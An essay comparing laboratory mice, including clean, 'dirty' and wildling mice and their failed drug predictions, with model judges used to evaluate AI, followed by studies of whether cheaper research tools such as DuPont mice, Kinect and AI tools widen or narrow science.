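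Researchers have measured what standard conditions leave out for laboratory mice and tested whether restoring it changes the results. Enriquez and colleagues explain that facilities began using filtered cages and strict hygiene in the 1980s to keep out known mouse diseases. Mice with genetic changes often had weak immune systems and needed the protection. Excluding disease also made breeding more reliable and results easier to repeat.

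The immunologist David Masopust suspected that laboratory mice lacked important immune cells. Scientific American's *Lab Mice Are Poor Models of the Human Immune System* reports that he once drove several hours to a barn to trap wild mice for comparison. In 2016, Beura, Masopust and colleagues tested the idea formally in *Normalizing the environment recapitulates adult human immune traits in laboratory mice*, comparing laboratory mice with mice from barns and pet stores. They looked in particular at CD8 T cells, which kill infected and cancerous cells. T cells are called "naive" until they have responded to an infection and "experienced" afterwards.

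*Leveraging mice with diverse microbial exposures for advances in osteoimmunology* reports that about 70% of circulating CD8 T cells in laboratory mice were naive and 5% were experienced, compared with 19% and 47% in pet store mice. In this respect, the laboratory mice resembled newborn babies, while the pet store mice resembled adult humans.

The team then housed laboratory mice with pet store mice. About a fifth of the laboratory mice died of infections within a few months, but the survivors' immune systems came to resemble those of adult humans. The laboratory mice were genetically almost identical, so the deaths of those with unsuitable genes can't explain the change. Tkach (2016) reports in *Better Dirty* that three days after infection with the bacterium *Listeria*, unexposed laboratory mice carried more than 10,000 times as many of the bacteria as pet store mice or laboratory mice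 that had lived with them.

Exposure to germs doesn't improve every immune response. A second team, led by Tiffany Reese, infected laboratory mice with two herpesviruses, influenza and an intestinal worm, then vaccinated them against yellow fever. Tkach and Saey (2016), in *'Dirty' mice make better human mimics*, both report that the infected mice made fewer antibodies than clean mice. A vaccine developer who tested only clean mice could therefore overestimate how well a vaccine would work in adults. *Cohousing with Dirty Mice Increases the Frequency of Memory T Cells* describes another experiment, in which cohousing improved protection against *Listeria* but didn't bring the same benefit against *Salmonella*.

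### Two drugs that failed in people

Rosshart, Herz and colleagues (2019), in *Laboratory mice born to wild mice have natural microbiota*, wanted to keep the genetic uniformity and restore the microbes, so they implanted embryos of a standard laboratory strain in wild female mice. The young, called "wildlings", had laboratory genes but picked up the bacteria, viruses and fungi of their wild mothers. Medical Xpress' *'Wildling' mice could help translate results in animal models* (2019) reports that the microbes remained stable over five generations. After a week of antibiotics, the wildlings' gut bacteria recovered fully, while those of ordinary laboratory mice did not.

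The team gave both kinds of mice two treatments that had worked in laboratory animals and then failed in people. One was a CD28 superagonist, an antibody that stimulates T cells. In laboratory mice it increased the number of regulatory T cells, which calm inflammation, but six healthy volunteers who received such a drug in London in 2006 suffered life-threatening inflammation. The other treatment, for septic shock, blocked TNF, a protein that promotes inflammation.

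| Treatment | Standard laboratory mice | Wildlings | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD28 superagonist | More regulatory T cells | Inflammation, no increase in regulatory T cells | Life-threatening inflammation |
| Blocking TNF during septic shock | Rescued | Not rescued | No benefit |

The wildlings matched people in both cases, which is strong evidence that standard housing can hide a dangerous drug response but weaker evidence that wildlings predict human responses in general. Rosshart and colleagues chose two treatments that they already knew had failed, so an animal in which every treatment failed would have matched people just as well. A fuller test would include drugs that work in people.

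Clean housing cannot explain every treatment that works in mice but fails in patients. Enriquez and colleagues report that only about 10% of treatments that looked promising in mouse studies have proved effective in patients, and they list several possible causes. Mouse and human immune systems differ in structure, inbred mice lack genetic variety, and standard rooms, at 22–24 °C, are cold enough to cause mice chronic stress. *The comparative immunology of wild and laboratory mice, Mus musculus domesticus* found that some innate responses, the body's first defenses against infection, were remarkably similar in wild and laboratory mice.

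### Why mice stayed clean

Price doesn't explain very well why laboratories use clean mice. Pet store mice are cheap, while keeping mice clean means paying for filtered air, sterilized food and constant testing. Laboratories paid for this because they wanted healthy animals and repeatable results. Once they had clean colonies, dirty mice became the expensive option, because their germs could ruin a nearby colony. Stephen Jameson, who co-led the 2016 study, told Tkach that mice his children could have kept in their bedrooms had to live in a special facility where researchers wore protective clothing.

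The immunologist Mark Davis told Lewis, in *Study: "Dirty" Mice More Humanlike*, that people had long known about the problem but mostly wanted to ignore it. That is one scientist's impression, but it fits the history. Researchers could have bought pet store mice and examined their blood at little cost decades before 2016.

Standardization didn't make laboratory mice the same everywhere. *A Model System for Feralizing Laboratory Mice in Large Farmyard-Like Pens* notes that their gut microbes and immune cells vary greatly between facilities, and suggests that artificial differences between laboratories may have replaced natural variation.

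Some researchers accept that most of their colleagues won't use a more realistic mouse unless it is also practical, and they are now trying to make mice with natural microbes easier to use. The hospital behind *A facility for laboratory mice with a natural microbiome at Charité* spent four years designing a building for wildlings. *Laboratory mice engrafted with natural gut microbiota possess a wildling-like phenotype* proposes giving natural gut microbes to ordinary laboratory mice, as a new standard that any laboratory could adopt. *Soil-derived microbiota induces T regulatory cells and protect against mouse colitis* describes a cheaper method that exposes mice to the environment and avoids the complicated embryo transfers that wildlings require.

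### The case for a few species

Concentrating on a few species has produced knowledge that work spread across many species could not have matched. *Model species in evo-devo* (Bolker, 2014) credits research on a handful of core species with an extraordinarily detailed understanding of the basic genes and mechanisms of development, but warns that these species may not be enough for studying how development evolves. Each result makes the next one easier. Once a fly gene has been mapped, anyone with the same stock can use it to locate another gene. If the research had been spread over 280 species, with a few papers on each, most laboratories would have had to start from the beginning.

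Findings in one species can also apply to others because species are related. In the 1980s biologists discovered that genes controlling the layout of a fly's body have close relatives in mice and humans. That discovery helped start evo-devo, the study of how changes in development drive evolution. In *The choice of model organisms in evo-devo*, Jenner and Wills call work on the standard species crucial to founding the field, even though researchers in the field now want a more balanced sample of species.

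Mice have contributed directly to medicine as well. Asimov Press argues that without them there might have been no polio vaccine, organ transplants or GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. We can't know what researchers would have achieved with other animals, but many of the experiments couldn't ethically have used people. When engineered mice later became cheaper and easier to obtain, researchers used them to study a wider range of questions.

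Enriquez and colleagues suggest using inbred mice to work out a mechanism and genetically varied mice to check how widely it applies. A director at the drug company Janssen told Tkach that his team uses animals only to study mechanisms and turns to human data as soon as possible. Either approach would remove much of the danger of relying on a standard animal, provided researchers take the second step.

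### How far the comparison with synthetic raters goes

Inbred mice and model judges save money because they are cheaper than the humans they replace and give such uniform results that a study needs fewer observations. They also share a weakness. Enriquez and colleagues cite a description of inbred mice as "multiple copies of one individual", and a thousand verdicts from one model judge likewise come from a single rater. Adding strains or models helps only if they differ in the right way, and nine model judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

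Bolker's argument about selection also applies to model judges. Fast development and insensitivity to the environment go together because of how species evolved, whereas researchers create a similar connection in model judges by picking the model and prompt that agree best with the majority of people. This favors consistent judges, so it tends to remove the slips and minority opinions that someone studying human raters needs.

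AlpacaFarm randomly flipped verdicts to imitate one effect of human variability, without reproducing its causes. Rosshart and colleagues instead restored a cause, exposure to natural microbes, and then checked whether two drug responses followed. They had not adjusted the microbes to produce the right drug results, so the match is more informative. A similar test for a synthetic rater would be to give it the time limits, forgetfulness or differing values that affect people, and see whether it makes human errors without further tuning.

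Mice resemble humans because the two species share ancestors, so a researcher who finds that a drug acts on the same gene in both has a physical reason to expect similar effects. A model judge's resemblance to humans comes from training on their writing, and often on their judgments as well. This lets it imitate people across a huge range of subjects, but it may reach the same verdict for different reasons. Its agreement with people on ordinary answers is therefore a weak guide to how it will judge unusual ones, such as those that a system produces after heavy optimization.

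Model judges are much easier to check, however. A researcher can cheaply show the same two answers to a person and a model, and compare their judgments in an afternoon. The developers of the CD28 drug could learn how people would respond only by giving it to them, and six volunteers nearly died. Biologists therefore had a better excuse for relying on their substitute than researchers who don't compare a model judge with people.

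This advantage shrinks as the questions get harder. Comparing single verdicts didn't reveal that over-optimization was missing from AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 version, and people can't provide a reliable standard for work that is too difficult for them to assess. For such work, researchers can only test a model judge on easier questions and hope the results carry over. Drug developers do the same when they go from mice to people, but they have a shared biology to support the step.

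## What happened to research when a tool became cheaper

When a tool gets cheaper and research shifts towards it, the lower price may have caused the shift, or something else may explain both. Model judges became affordable in 2023, just as interest in chatbots surged, and that interest would have changed what researchers studied even if the judges had stayed expensive.

A natural experiment can help separate the two explanations. In such an experiment, an outside event that researchers neither caused nor expected lowers the cost of one tool but not of a similar one. Suppose papers using the first tool rise from 100 to 150 a year, while papers using the second rise from 100 to 120. If both counts would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the first would have reached 120 without the event, so the event accounts for the rise from 120 to 150, or 25%. Nobody can observe directly whether that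 assumption holds, but researchers can check whether the two counts grew at similar rates before the event.

### Engineered mice

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for altering mouse genes. One produced cancer-prone animals called Oncomice, and the other, Cre-lox, could switch off a gene in a single tissue. To use the mice legally, scientists needed a license that required yearly reports to DuPont, limited informal sharing with colleagues and gave the company a claim on revenue from any resulting product. Very few institutions signed. Developing a new mouse took at least 18 months and could still infringe the patents. The US National Institutes of Health then persuaded DuPont to let academics use Cre-lox mice from 1998 and Oncomice from 1999 without royalties or claims on later products.

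Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared 130 of the DuPont mice with 2,041 others. Most of the others were knock-out mice, in which scientists had deleted a gene. The University of Utah had a patent on that technique but never enforced it, so access to knock-out mice didn't change. Scientists who use a mouse normally cite the article that introduced it. Before the agreements, articles on the DuPont mice gained citations at about the same rate as those on knock-out mice.

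Afterwards, the DuPont mice received 30% more citations a year than the comparison predicted. The increase was 22% in the first three years, after a two-year allowance for publishing delays, and 43% in later years. Much of the increase came from researchers and subjects new to each mouse.

| Citations to the DuPont mice | Change relative to the other mice |
|---|---|
| Senior authors who had never cited the mouse | +38% |
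| Senior authors who had cited it before | +13% (could be chance) |
| Keywords new to the mouse | +26% |
| Keywords already linked to it | −7.5% (could be chance) |

The new keywords suggest that research became more varied. If they had come only from an increase in the number of papers, familiar keywords should have become more frequent too, and they didn't.

The type of research that grew also depended on which obstacle the agreements removed. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and citations to them in basic research journals more than doubled, while those in applied journals stayed the same. Scientists could already get Oncomice, but commercial work with them risked a legal dispute. The increase in citations to Oncomice was in applied journals, where they rose 57%. A general rise in the popularity of engineered mice wouldn't easily explain this difference.

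The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Aghion's lecture slides, *Économie de la science* (2016), include an estimate that allows for a separate long-term trend for the DuPont mice. In that estimate, the initial increase is only about 15% and barely statistically significant, though it grows by about 5% a year.

The study also measures variety in the use of each mouse rather than in biology as a whole. Murray and colleagues think that scientists put off by the license had worked on other projects, so some of the new research probably replaced work of that kind. But the version they published in 2016 found that open access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, which is some evidence that the new research did not simply replace other work.

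### A $150 motion sensor

In November 2010 Microsoft launched Kinect, an accessory that let people control video games by moving their bodies. A week later a Spanish student released free software that connected it to ordinary computers. Researchers who study how machines perceive movement had been using 3D cameras that cost $10,000 to $20,000, and had to write their own programs to clean up and interpret the images. Kinect cost $150 and did much of that processing automatically.

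In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) studied engineers and computer scientists from four years before the launch to four years after. They matched motion-sensing researchers with others who had published about as much, on a similarly wide range of subjects and with as many co-authors. An algorithm sorted their papers' abstracts into about 50 topics. The table gives the increase relative to the matched researchers.

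| | Already in motion sensing | Newcomers | Newcomers, without their motion-sensing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 9% | 65% | 36% |
| Topics, counting repeats | 8% | 65% | 36% |
| Different topics | 5% | 43% | 21% |

The figures for newcomers are probably too high. Furman and Teodoridis defined newcomers as people who began publishing on motion sensing after the launch, and anyone who takes up a new subject has broadened their work by definition. Leaving out the motion-sensing papers doesn't fully solve this, because people who were already expanding their research may have been the most likely to try Kinect. The estimate for people already in the field, which avoids this problem, is small.

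In every column, the number of different topics rose less than the number of papers. Researchers therefore seem to have covered more topics by publishing more papers rather than by making each paper more unusual.

Furman and Teodoridis give more credit to the programming the camera saved than to its low price, because a camera was a small part of an established laboratory's budget. They note that both rich and poor institutions gained, but accept that they can't separate the two causes. The same problem arises with model judges, which save researchers time as well as money.

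### When a decent option is already known

Both experiments suggest that cheaper tools widen research. The main argument for the opposite effect is about information rather than price. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows how knowing about one fairly good option can stop a whole group from looking for a better one.

In a version of their model with made-up numbers, five researchers choose among five projects over two rounds. Each project has a 60% chance of being worth 0, a 20% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth 10. The researchers choose in turn, learn the value of every chosen project at the end of the round, and then choose again. Several researchers can pick the same project, and each receives its full value.

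If they know nothing at the start, an untried project is worth 3 on average. Each researcher picks a different one, since the choices are equally good and trying more projects gives everyone more information for the second round. There is a 67% chance that at least one project is worth 10, and all five then move to the best one. Each can expect about 11 over the two rounds.

Now suppose they know from the start that one project is worth 5. Choosing it twice brings in 10. A researcher who tries an unknown project first can expect 3 in the first round and 6 in the second, because there is a 20% chance of finding a 10 and otherwise the 5 is still available. The total is only 9, so everyone chooses the known project and nobody finds a 10. The group would have been better off if one person had explored, because that person would have lost 1 on average while each of the other four would have gained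 1 on average from the result.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the idea by having people play a similar game online. Revealing a medium-value project reduced the group's earnings by 5% and its chance of finding the best project by 56%. Revealing a poor project made no significant difference, and revealing an excellent one helped.

They then looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. A later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely for diseases where scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000 than for those where they had found only unpromising ones. Finding a moderately promising gene early delayed the breakthrough by an average of 2.8 years, and scientists tried far fewer new genes after such a find.

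One possible objection is that those diseases had no better gene to find. To address it, the team used the fact that a human gene is cheaper to study if mice have it too. Scientists therefore tend to study shared genes first, and it is partly luck whether those genes matter much for a particular disease. An analysis based on this chance variation confirmed the result. The analysis would be misleading if shared genes also affected later breakthroughs in some other way, for instance by making certain diseases easier to study throughout the period.

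### More papers on fewer topics

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence of narrowing. It covers 41.3 million papers, which, according to Physics World, span physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine from 1980 to 2025. A language model identified the papers that had used AI. It scored 0.875 against experts' labels, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no missed papers.

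Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. But the range of topics they covered together was 4.63% smaller, and scientists engaged with each other's work 22% less.

This compares scientists who chose to use AI with scientists who didn't, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the two natural experiments. Scientists with large laboratories or plenty of data may have been more likely to adopt AI, and they may have worked on popular topics even without it. Many of the AI tools in papers going back to 1980 also have little in common with a language model that grades answers.

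The result is compatible with the Kinect study, because individual researchers can broaden their work while the field narrows. Suppose ten researchers each study a different topic, and then someone releases a cheap tool that works on only three of those topics. If everyone switches to two of those three, each researcher covers twice as many topics as before, but the field covers three instead of ten. Furman and Teodoridis measured the range of each person's work, and Murray and colleagues measured the range of work on each mouse, so neither study would have detected this kind of narrowing.

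### What decides between widening and narrowing

A tool that works on many questions is less likely to narrow a field. Cre-lox could switch off almost any gene, and researchers used Kinect for everything from robots to physical rehabilitation. AI tools help some kinds of research more than others. *AI in Science* argues that their benefits differ between biology, which has plenty of data, and physics, where anomalies are rare, and that they help more obviously with design than with finding new questions. Synthetic raters can judge writing on nearly any subject, which favors a wider range of research. But they are poor substitutes for people in research on how people disagree or make mistakes, so they could still draw effort away from those questions.

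Access matters because newcomers bring different interests. Most of the growth in the mouse study came from scientists who hadn't used the animal before. Synthetic raters have similarly made evaluation affordable for small groups, though newcomers who need lawyers or doctors as raters gain much less. The new groups may also rely on the same few models, which share many errors, whereas the 1998 and 1999 agreements covered more than 200 different mice.

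Rewards affect whether anyone explores beyond the cheap tool's range. Suppose journals in the five-project example gave half as much credit for work on a project whose value everyone already knew. That project would bring in 2.5 a round, less than the 3 a researcher could expect from an untried one. Hoelzemann and colleagues found that the narrowing weakened when latecomers earned less than pioneers, though they note that strong competition can make researchers rush and do worse work. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a page about research by Hao's team, warns that local incentives will probably keep pushing scientists to optimize what they already know.

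Reviewers' acceptance of synthetic raters points towards a narrower range of research questions. Conferences have accepted many text-generation papers that used model judges and reported no human evaluation, much as translation reviewers were satisfied with BLEU. Alignment researchers who pay for human judgments may therefore get little extra credit for them, unless reviewers agree that only people can answer the question.

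None of these studies covers alignment research. A similar study could count the papers published before and after 2023 on questions that model judges handle well and on questions they handle badly. The surge of interest in chatbots would complicate the comparison, since it probably favored the first kind of question regardless of price. A funder could run a cleaner test by offering free human raters to a random half of the groups that apply, then comparing what the two halves study.
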